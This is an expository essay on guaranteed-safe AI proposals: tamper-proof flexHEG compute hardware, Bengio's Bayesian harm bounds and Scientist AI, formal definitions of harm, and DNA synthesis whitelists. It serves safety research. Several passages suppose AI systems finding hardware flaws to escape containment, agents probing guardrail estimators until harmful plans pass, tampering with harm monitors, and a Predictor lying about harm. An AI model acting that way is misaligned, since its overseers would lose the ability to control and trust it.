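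Tegmark and Omohundro describe a published attack in which a saboteur adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. Each time a rarely used instruction runs, the capacitor charges slightly, and when the charge is high enough, a back door opens. Tests that seldom use this instruction will find nothing. Their list of unsolved problems includes protected manufacturing, hardware that is easy to inspect, a mathematical framework for compliant hardware, formal models of tamper detection, and trustworthy sensors. For sensors they ask only for "extremely high confidence", which is less than proof.

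Ammann replied to Dickson that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular device. A chip with a secret key can sign a statement that it is running the program the proof covers. She acknowledged that people also need to trust that nobody has tampered with the chip. A signature shows only that someone used the key, so a thief who has copied it can sign from any machine. She therefore referred to a hardware project that she and Dalrymple were helping to design.

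### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Ammann and Dalrymple, describes devices called flexHEGs. ARIA commissioned the project, which is based on an idea of Dalrymple's. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip. The design would be public so that rival states could inspect it.

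The guarantee processor mainly verifies claims about computing. Suppose three groups of chips train an AI model, contributing 3 × 10²⁴, 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Each group signs a receipt for its share, and the processors add up the shares to get 9 × 10²⁴. They can then certify that the training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations without revealing the exact total. A government could check that a company or rival state has respected a limit while letting it keep its methods secret.

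Owners could also configure the devices to enforce rules, for example by halting any training run that exceeds the limit. A group of states might have to approve any change to these rules. The processor could block the chip unless it receives an update about every three months, which would stop owners from keeping outdated rules indefinitely.

This is much weaker than a proof that an AI system will do no harm. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for security flaws. The chip can verify how much the program computed, but not whether the owner intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

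Dalrymple's original vision was closer to that of Tegmark and Omohundro. The device would have been free of software bugs, completely tamper-proof, and able to enforce an agreed set of rules by itself. It would never have reported to any authority, and no authority would have needed to know its location. The rules would also have limited what later rules could require. In an appendix, Petrie and colleagues judged that key parts of this vision were probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Malicious intent leaves no reliable trace on a chip, and many safety properties are still too vague to check automatically. People would also have to trust that the enclosure and the update mechanism were almost flawless before either was in wide use.

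They concluded that early versions would need occasional physical inspections, which would require a register of who owns each device and where it is. Dickson had predicted something close to this eight months earlier, though he expected continuous inspections. Two leading proponents of GS AI had thus accepted much of his point about knowing which machine a proof describes.

Inspections can work well for the purpose that flexHEG now serves. If a state tampers with 5 per cent of its 10,000 chips, and inspectors examine 100 at random with a method that always detects tampering, the chance that they find at least one is

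1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent.

A state that wants to train a large AI model in secret needs many chips, so inspections are a serious deterrent. If the state tampers with just one chip, the inspectors have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Tegmark and Omohundro's defence must also hold in that case, because a single compromised drone or laboratory machine could cause the harm.

### What tamper-proof hardware can withstand

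Banks and other organisations have used tamper-resistant chips for decades to protect their cryptographic keys. The strictest level of FIPS 140, an American security standard, requires devices to detect and respond to physical attacks. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four devices at that level, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM device. The makers reveal little about how their defences work, whereas rival states would need an open design. Petrie and Aarne thought states could probably defeat even the best enclosures, but could not estimate the cost per device.

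AI chips are harder to enclose than small cryptographic chips because each can produce up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. One option is to push the air through a metal foam with no straight path from one side to the other, and use radio waves to detect changes in the foam.

Designers can detect a break-in by embedding a fine conducting mesh in the walls and measuring its resistance. They can disable the chip by discharging capacitors through it, triggering thousands of tiny built-in switches that cannot be reset, or igniting a thin layer of reactive material. False alarms are expensive because all these responses permanently disable the chip. If each of 100,000 chips has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in a year, the owner would lose about 100 working chips annually.

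The enclosure's size involves a similar compromise. A large enclosure around a whole rack of chips is easier to design, but somebody has to open it when a chip fails. If a rack holds 72 chips and each has a 2 per cent chance of failing within a year, at least one will fail in about 77 per cent of racks. Designers could include spare chips so that the enclosure can stay shut, or build many more, smaller enclosures.

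The software protections already available in data centres are weaker. Processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can run programs in isolated areas and sign statements about what they are running. *Provably safe systems* mentions Intel's version as an existing building block. Petrie and Aarne point out that researchers occasionally find serious flaws in such systems that attackers can exploit without opening the machine. Attackers with physical access have further options. A chip normally checks the manufacturer's signature before it accepts new control software, but disturbing the voltage at the right moment can make an unprotected chip accept a forgery.

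Speed is another problem. The authors wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the next wave of data centres. But they estimated that chips with the hardware built in would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, from when a manufacturer began work. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when the report was finished, the new chips would not have displaced older ones until about the end of 2028 on the fastest estimate.

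They therefore favoured adding parts to existing chips, in particular replacing the network card through which a server exchanges data with other servers. A separate company could make the card, but an attacker could more easily disconnect it from the AI chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a June 2025 paper that supports the idea, still described flexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules".

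### How capable an AI system can hardware restrain?

Proponents disagree about how far such protection extends. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI cannot do what is provably impossible, "no matter how superintelligent" it is. Ammann said in January 2025 that she wants GS AI to handle AI systems that may be too manipulative for people to talk to safely, but not those able to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Dalrymple describes the limit in terms of time, and expects containment to hold for at least 20 or 30 years.

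Ammann's ceiling addresses an old worry about proofs that rely on physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof might lose relevance "when physics next gets revised". If an AI system understood physics better than those guarding it, it could use effects that their model does not include.

In his exchange with Dickson's readers, Omohundro took this possibility seriously and thought superintelligent systems might well find a complete theory of physics. He answered that the known laws fail only under extreme conditions, which are hard to create. The Large Hadron Collider, which reaches about 10¹³ electronvolts, needs a ring of magnets 27 kilometres long, and an AI system could hardly build one unnoticed. He wanted engineers to calculate how much time and energy an AI system would need to reach such conditions, and to design infrastructure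 that detects any attempt. People would also have to restrict the necessary equipment until they understood the physics. This is more defensible than the 2023 paper's position, but it makes the guarantee depend on surveillance and on limits to what the AI system can build.

Overlooked effects of known physics are probably a nearer danger than new physics. Rowhammer exploited one that chip designers had failed to guard against. An AI system well below Ammann's ceiling might find another in the chips it runs on, and would have constant opportunities to experiment on them. To rule this out, Ammann would have to lower the ceiling to AI systems that cannot find unknown flaws in their own hardware, or show that the hardware has none. Dalrymple's estimate also has to allow for AI systems searching for such flaws. Whether a container lasts 30 years depends on how quickly AI systems find them and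 how quickly engineers remove them, and the container can fail if an AI system finds even one first.

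## Probabilistic guarantees from Bayesian inference

When experts disagree, as they often do about epidemics or the climate, they have no single world model to audit. The Bayesian approach instead has a machine weigh many theories, use the plausible ones to estimate each action's chance of harm, and reject any action for which that chance exceeds a limit.

Bengio's February 2024 proposal, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, starts from a weakness of ordinary machine learning. A network trained to fit its data is likely to settle on one explanation, even if others fit equally well. For example, hospital records might show that patients who take a certain drug die more often. Either the drug is harmful or doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients, and more records of the same kind may never show which explanation is right. A network that has adopted one explanation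 can be confidently wrong about what would happen if everyone took the drug.

Bengio would represent each theory as a computer program. A program that takes *L* bits to describe gets a prior probability proportional to 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves it. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the probability that the theory assigned to the observed data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which gives each theory's posterior probability. If the correct theory is among those with a high posterior, and none of those predicts serious harm from an action, then the correct theory doesn't predict it either. The machine therefore searches for a theory with a high posterior that predicts serious harm from the action, and does not take the action if it finds one.

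### A reactor and two theories

Suppose an AI system at a chemical plant proposes to run a reactor hotter than anyone has tried. Theory A has a posterior probability of 0.99 and puts the chance of an explosion at 0.001. Theory B, in which a rare impurity makes the reaction run out of control, has a posterior probability of 0.01 and puts the chance at 0.5. The average, weighted by how probable each theory is, is

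0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006.

A cautious rule would instead use the worst prediction of any theory that is not too improbable compared with the leading one. Theory B is just over 1 per cent as probable as theory A. If the plant accepts a risk of at most 0.01, the verdicts are:

| Rule | Estimated chance of an explosion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both theories | 0.006 | Allow |
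| Worst theory at least 1 per cent as probable as the leading one | 0.5 | Reject |
| Worst theory at least 5 per cent as probable as the leading one | 0.001 | Allow |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the cautious rule's result depends only on the cut-off. At 5 per cent, the rule is more permissive than the plain average because it excludes theory B.

If the posteriors are right, about six in 1,000 such decisions would end in an explosion, and the average is a sensible guide when a company can absorb the losses. The most pessimistic theory matters more when a single failure would be intolerable. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, but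 the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk is never lower than the correct one. Their theorems extend this argument to theories that are not equally plausible.

### Independent data

The simpler theorem assumes that the true theory is on the machine's list with a prior above zero, that the list is countable (its entries can be numbered), that no two theories give the same probabilities to all observations, and that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the true theory's posterior approaches 1, so after enough observations it stays higher than any other theory's.

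The machine multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. Call that theory's posterior *p* and its chance of harm *h*, and write *p*\* and *h*\* for the true theory. Once the true theory leads, *p*\* is at least *p*, so

*p*\* × *h* ≥ *p* × *h* ≥ *p*\* × *h*\*.

Dividing by *p*\* shows that *h* is at least *h*\*. The chosen theory therefore never understates the true risk from that point on.

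For the reactor, the products are 0.00099 for theory A and 0.005 for theory B, so the machine reports 0.5. But if theory A put the chance of an explosion at 0.02, its product would be 0.0198 and the machine would report 0.02, even if theory B were true. This is consistent with the theorem because theory B is not yet the more probable theory. The theorem does not give the number of observations the machine needs.

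The number of observations needed depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. Suppose a sensor reads high 50 per cent of the time under theory A and 60 per cent of the time under theory B. If theory B is true but starts at odds of 1 to 99, it takes about 230 readings on average for the two theories to become equally probable. If the figures are 50 and 51 per cent, it takes about 23,000. If the theories' predictions differ only at temperatures that nobody has tried, no number of readings at ordinary temperatures will distinguish them. The theorem's assumptions exclude this last case, though it is natural to expect it when an action is new and dangerous.

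### Dependent data

An AI system's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are seldom independent. The more general theorem does not require independent data or that theories make different predictions. Under these weaker conditions, the true theory may never become the most probable, but for any δ between 0 and 1, its posterior never drops below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ.

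The proof works like the certificate for the overheating machine, except that the gambler's holding is now one divided by the true theory's posterior. If the prior is 0.2, the gambler starts with 5 pounds. The posterior falls to 0.01 only if the holding reaches 100 pounds. Because the game is never favourable to the gambler, the chance of that is at most 5 in 100.

The machine can therefore keep the true theory in view by using a low enough cut-off α. If

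α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst prediction among the remaining theories is never below the true risk, at any time and for any action. Bengio and colleagues compare each theory with the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones. The guarantee also covers the reactor's simpler rule, which compares each theory with the leading one and keeps at least as many.

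This theorem holds with limited data, but it requires very low cut-offs. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05. A cut-off of 1 per cent then works only if the true theory's prior was above 0.2, and a cut-off of 5 per cent never works, because the prior would have to exceed 1. Bengio's preference for short programs makes the required cut-offs far smaller. Even if the machine could pick out the true theory from a library of 67 million by a 26-bit catalogue number, the theory's prior would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the cut-off would have to be below one in a billion. A new theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe would need a cut-off of about 10⁻³⁰³.

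At such levels the machine has to consider theories that almost nobody would take seriously, and some of them will predict disaster from almost any action. The first open problem the paper lists is how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a standard problem modelled on a row of slot machines. An agent chooses among ten arms for up to 25 turns. Each arm has a known pattern of ten zeros and ones, and its average reward is the number of places where both this pattern and a hidden pattern of the same length have a 1. Each pull adds random noise to the reward. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden patterns as equally likely and updates these probabilities after every pull. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the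 highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with several guardrails that blocked any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a limit. One "cheating" guardrail used the true pattern. It had almost no explosions with a strict limit but many with a limit of 0.1, because 25 pulls with a 10 per cent risk each carry about a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

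The cautious rule's performance depended heavily on its cut-off. With a cut-off near 1, it used little more than the leading theory, rarely blocked an arm and often let the bandit explode. With a cut-off near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The rule for independent data, which the researchers applied even though the data were dependent, was about as conservative as the cautious rule with a low cut-off.

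Each hidden pattern has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives 95 per cent confidence only for cut-offs below about 0.00005. With much higher cut-offs, the rule still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the safer arms. When an arm had a 50 per cent chance of exploding, the rule usually underestimated that chance at high cut-offs. A high overall rate of overestimates can therefore hide underestimates for dangerous actions, where they matter most.

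The experiment measures how much is lost by being cautious under favourable conditions. The true pattern was always among the 1,024 candidates, a computer could weigh them all exactly, and everyone knew what counted as an explosion. Each of these conditions can fail outside the laboratory.

### When the true theory is missing

The paper uses a coin to show what happens if the true theory has a prior of zero. Suppose the coin is fair, but the machine considers only two theories, that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time or 40 per cent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 per cent theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which puts the odds at about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one of the theories. The machine is then almost certain of a false theory, and as the tosses continue it will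 keep switching between the two forever.

When the true theory is not among the hypotheses, the posterior generally concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the data. Those theories may still predict harm poorly. For example, a theory that matches every ordinary reading from the reactor can be completely wrong about what an impurity does at a higher temperature.

Bengio's safeguard is a broad list of theories. Computer programs can express any computable theory, so he is confident that the list includes at least the best explanation a human could conceive. But the theorems require a theory that assigns the right probability to every observation, and the best human explanation of a chemical plant will not do that.

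The world-model camp faces a similar danger, since a sound overapproximation fails if something happens that the model rules out. But its model can be much vaguer. It can set a limit on a temperature without giving a probability to each reading, whereas Bayes' rule cannot be used to score a theory that gives no probabilities. The Bayesian approach tolerates errors better. One false claim in an audited model can invalidate the whole proof, but any number of false theories on the Bayesian list can only make the machine more cautious, as long as the true theory is also on the list.

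### Networks that overlook theories

Computing the exact posterior is infeasible, but Bengio hopes that a neural network's estimate will approach it as the network grows and trains for longer. He sorts the network's possible errors by how dangerous they are. Slightly wrong probabilities are manageable, because developers can measure the error and add a margin. Giving substantial probability to a false theory makes the network too cautious. The serious danger is a "missing mode", a plausible theory to which the network gives almost no probability.

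If the network gives theory B a probability of one in ten million instead of one in a hundred, the cautious rule gives 0.001 for the reactor at either cut-off. Checking the network by drawing theories from it is unlikely to help, since 10,000 draws have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including theory B.

Bengio suggests also drawing theories from a more exploratory generator. He would have the machine read the scientific literature too, so that it misses only theories that humans have also missed. His prior favors published theories, because citing one takes fewer bits than spelling out a new one. These measures should make missing modes rarer, but none of them measures how many remain.

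The errors are especially dangerous if an AI agent learns to look for them. If the estimator wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that submits 10,000 such plans can expect ten approvals. Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors leave open how to stop an agent from finding these errors.

The strongest argument against the Bayesian approach is that it has no equivalent of the proof checker that catches the networks' mistakes in Dalrymple's design. Bengio partly conceded this in 2024, when he wrote that a mathematical proof that no plausible theory predicts harm would be "even better" than searching for such a theory and finding none, and named Dalrymple's work as the way to get such a proof. The proof would still have to start from the right posteriors. If it relied on the network's estimates, it would omit every theory the network had overlooked.

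### Harm as one more estimate

In the theorems, harm is a yes-or-no event to which each theory assigns a probability. Developers do not have to define harm mathematically, but they do need data that carry information about it. Bengio would describe harm in ordinary language, perhaps drawing on a text such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and let the machine weigh every plausible reading. The world-model camp has to commit to a formal specification, which is harder to write but open to inspection. A Bayesian machine can avoid committing to one reading too early, but if it overlooks the reading people intended, that is another missing mode.

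A further problem is that data about harm may come from a monitoring system. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the monitor records it. While the monitor works, both theories make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. If someone disables it, the new data favour the second theory, which is the wrong one, because they show only what the monitor recorded.

Bengio and colleagues found a limited defence against tampering. With a low enough cut-off, the machine very probably continues to consider both theories until the monitor first fails. If tampering is a harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The defence has to work the first time, because the evidence starts to count against the true theory once an attempt succeeds.

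### Who may discard a theory

If the reactor's engineers cannot exclude the impurity, a sound world model must allow for it. The verifier will then reject the higher temperature, however improbable theory B is, unless the engineers can defend a low enough upper limit on the chance of an impurity. In effect, the world-model camp applies a probability cut-off of zero to the theories people have written into the model. A Bayesian machine, by contrast, can drop theory B by itself once the evidence against it is strong enough.

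The Bayesian camp sees this as a reason to prefer learning. People cannot write down every rival theory in biology or economics, and Hatfield-Dodds doubted that a sound model would leave any useful action open. A machine that updates its beliefs can become less cautious as it learns. The world-model camp can reply that dropping theory B is the most dangerous step in the procedure and should not happen unseen inside an opaque network. When an engineer deletes the impurity from an audited model, colleagues see the change.

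*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique on an internet forum, accepts the theorems as genuine but asks whether anything outside the system can enforce their assumptions. The world-model camp can point to a public audit as a partial answer, but nobody can audit whether the true theory has a prior above 0.2, or even above one in a billion.

### Scientist AI

Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a machine. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists. The central component of its design, called Scientist AI, is a Predictor that answers questions with probabilities. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts the Predictor with today's assistants, which learn to please their users and so to care about the effects of their answers.

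Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, break agency down into intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase the machine's intelligence while limiting its goals and its means to act. The most detailed account came in July 2026 from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It describes three stages:

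1. Software labels the training data. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something, such as "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward". The Predictor then has to work out whether the claim is true, and does not learn to repeat it.
2. The Predictor learns to estimate the posterior probability of any statement, given the labelled data. A second network, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements that bear on a question, much like the steps of an argument.
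3. Ordinary code decides whether to release an answer. A guardrail asks the Predictor how much the release would increase the chance of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

Training must not reward the Predictor for what its answers cause in the world, a condition the paper calls consequence-invariance. Developers therefore can't choose among saved versions of the Predictor by how well each performs in use, which is a normal way to improve software. They may still record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run.

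A simple example shows how this could prevent hidden steering. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts influence the direction. If up and down are interchangeable in everything the Predictor knows, a consequence-invariant Predictor cannot push the number towards 5 without pushing it equally towards −5. It could still push the number towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. How much protection this gives in practice depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyse.

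### The 2026 theorem

The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause too much harm even behind its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers depart from the exact posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

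probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in each band, and training increases that share at most a hundredfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000. The proof is short because a limit that holds in every band also holds overall. The difficulty is in establishing the two numbers, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate either in practice.

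The paper argues that *R* would be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and for each user the guardrail has to misjudge 100 separate messages. If the misjudgements were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of misjudging all 10,000 messages would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But neural networks often make related errors. A Predictor that made the single error of treating flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages. If one Predictor in 1,000 made that error, *R* would be at least 0.001.

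The argument that *C* is small depends on consequence-invariance. If training never rewards an outcome in the world, it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors, though it might still favour them by accident.

Even a safe Predictor needs a guardrail that works over many answers. The guardrail limits how much each answer may increase the odds of harm (the chance that harm happens divided by the chance that it does not). If each answer may increase the odds by 10 per cent, 100 answers could multiply them by almost 14,000 and raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 1.4 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable.

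### A different safety claim

The 2024 theorems bound the chance of harm under the true theory. The 2026 theorem measures harm by the posterior, which averages over theories. In the reactor example, its guardrail would use 0.006 rather than theory B's 0.5. If the posterior misses a hazard, a Predictor that also misses it does not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. They also exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

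The newer paper addresses confidently wrong predictions separately, with a weaker guarantee. It assumes that the Predictor converges to the exact posterior, and shows that such predictions then become rare with enough computation. It still assumes that the models of the world the machine considers include a correct one.

In return, the theorem covers a danger that the earlier ones left out: the network estimating the probabilities might develop aims of its own and lie about harm. This is an improvement, because no rule for combining estimates works if the estimator is deceptive. But LawZero's main safety claim used to be about the risk of each action, and it is now about the honesty of the network that assesses that risk.

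*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that the design would have the same alignment failures as AI agents. In response, LawZero proposes putting any agency into separate code that people can audit. The July paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work, along with manipulated questions and groups of interacting Predictors. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

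The paper reports no trained Predictor. It sets requirements for the labelling software but provides no finished algorithm, and it rules out starting from an existing language model, so developers would have to train the Predictor from scratch. LawZero has published experiments on other companies' models. In one experiment, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained.

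Nvidia has since donated computing resources for larger experiments, in July 2026, and Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars in September (LawZero, 2026). On its research page, LawZero calls the design "safe-by-design" and its predictions "transparent, auditable and verifiable". The July paper makes a more careful claim, that under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes more than a chosen amount of additional harm.

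LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. Researchers could then train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones. If they found many in one band, that would refute the assumption that *R* is small, but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, finding none would not be enough to confirm it.

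## What counts as harm: the specification and the case of DNA synthesis

Omohundro, Ammann and Dalrymple all want a gatekeeper that relies on a small proof checker, but they have proposed three different specifications for protecting people from artificial viruses. Omohundro would have the gatekeeper enforce a list of approved DNA sequences. Ammann would have it check whether a sequence could help a virus to enter human cells. Dalrymple would leave genetic sequences alone and verify a factory that makes masks.

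### Rules, learned concepts and proxies

The easiest specifications to write cover one property of one system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers routinely write them for controllers, for example to keep a robot from colliding with anything. It often helps to specify the whole system instead of its parts. A rule that a self-driving car must not hit a pedestrian is easy to state in terms of positions in a world model, even though nobody can formally state which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian.

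The coalition's paper also requires that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. If a specification rewards a grid operator's AI system for every extra unit of spare capacity, the system always has a reason to build more. If the specification instead requires 10 per cent spare capacity, the system gains nothing by building beyond that.

If designers cannot define a concept, they can train a network to recognise it and use the network inside a logical rule, such as "never make anything that the network labels dangerous". A proof can show that the machine follows this rule, but not that the network's labels are correct. The labels may match people's judgements in ordinary cases and still be wrong once an AI system searches for designs that the network won't label dangerous. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes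 a target.

Designers can also try to learn the entire specification from what people do, but behaviour seldom reveals a unique set of preferences, even with unlimited data. If a driver always takes the motorway, which is both faster and free of traffic lights, no number of journeys will show whether the driver cares about speed or about avoiding lights. A machine that guesses wrongly will choose the wrong road when the faster one has traffic lights and the slower one doesn't.

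### A formal definition of harm

The most thorough attempt to define harm by hand comes from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, also co-wrote the coalition's paper. Their definition gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the person concerned. It also needs a default, which is roughly the level that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

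- The outcome is worse than the default.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

In their main example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and swerves into a safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. Bob's outcome is scored 0.5. Hitting the stationary car would have scored 0, and being unhurt would have scored 1, which is also the default. The swerve left Bob better off than doing nothing would have, so a simple comparison of the two finds no harm.

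The definition finds harm because its test for causes can hold other facts fixed. If we hold fixed that Bob never hit the stationary car, he would have been unhurt without the swerve. This result may look perverse, but simply comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise fails badly in other cases. That comparison implies that a fatal heart attack does a man no harm if a cannonball would have killed him a moment later.

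Beckers and colleagues therefore add a stricter category, which excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out worse. The swerve harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him. Bob disagrees, because he thinks he could have steered round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and Bob is right, the swerve counts as strict harm. A verifier's result can thus depend on which alternatives the modeller listed.

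The default matters just as much. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength that the default can vary, because this shows exactly where people disagree. For a safety specification, somebody has to choose the default before the verifier can start.

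In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers show that changing the default can reverse a decision. In their example, medication keeps a patient stable, an outcome valued at 0.5, while surgery has a 90 per cent chance of curing the patient (1) and a 10 per cent chance of killing them (0). If the default is full health, medication causes more expected harm than surgery. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery causes an expected harm of 0.05.

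Richens, Beard and Thompson offer a rival definition in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which compares each action with a default action instead of a default outcome. The two teams disagree about a case in which a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Doctors prefer the first, although 80 per cent of patients survive with either treatment, since half of those the first fails to cure survive anyway.

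Richens and his co-authors compare each treatment with doing nothing, and conclude that the first harms nobody while the second harms 10 per cent of patients. Beckers and colleagues also compare the treatments with each other. They put the harm at 20 per cent for the second treatment and 16 per cent for the first, because 20 per cent of patients given the first die and four-fifths of those would have survived with the second. They object that under Richens's definition, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. *Counterfactual harm* objects that Beckers's definition is too permissive, because causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

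This dispute affects ARIA's programme. In his 2026 thesis for the programme, Ammann suggests, as one possible specification, capping the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". By that standard, a controller that did nothing while a storm brought down the power grid would have done no harm. The baseline is reasonable for a gatekeeper that decides whether to allow an extra action, but not for a controller that has taken over running the grid.

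Computation is another obstacle, because deciding whether an action caused harm is intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues did not expect this to matter much in practice, but they had small causal models in mind, and a world model of a national grid would be far larger.

### A machine that stays uncertain

Russell would avoid writing a complete definition of harm. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot starts by assigning a probability to each possibility. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although nobody has programmed either aim.

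Suppose a machine is about to delete a folder of old files. It thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the owner wants them gone, which would be worth 10 points, and a 5 per cent chance that the owner needs them, which would cost 100. Deleting them at once has an expected value of

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

Asking first costs 1 point in annoyance but avoids the mistake, so its value is

0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

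The machine asks before deleting the files if it estimates more than a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, even though no rule requires it to. Below that, it deletes them without asking, so this protection disappears if the machine is wrongly 99.9 per cent sure.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that an AI system benefits the human within such a game. The verifier would then need a model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that this is demanding because what the robot should infer from an action depends on the human's whole strategy. If the owner renames the folder "old", the robot has to know what an owner who wanted to keep the files would have done instead.

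Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, eased some of the difficulties by finding a way to solve these games with exponentially less computation. Their method also allows for humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the humans chose actions that taught the robot what they wanted. But the basic game still has one human, whose preferences the robot serves, and this is a serious weakness if that human is the source of the danger.

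### A machine that makes DNA to order

Laboratories use synthesis machines to make DNA for research and medicine. A machine that learned its customer's preferences would not protect anyone from a customer who wanted to start an epidemic. To do that, the machine would have to follow a rule that represents everyone else's interests.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains two very different safety rules for DNA synthesis. In one passage, Dalrymple and colleagues include synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the tasks that need no complex specification. In a later example, the system must reject any sequence that people could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accept beneficial ones. This second rule needs a world model of how molecules cause disease, whereas the first needs only a list.

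Dickson attacked the second in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells in a human body for one year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much simulated cell-time, even if human cells were that simple.

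Omohundro replied that nobody needs such a prediction, because the machine should refuse whenever people cannot tell whether a sequence is safe. He proposed that a biosafety board draw up a *whitelist* of permitted sequences. The machine would make a sequence only if it carried the board's digital signature, and tamper-proof hardware would enforce this. A committee that oversees new research could sign further sequences.

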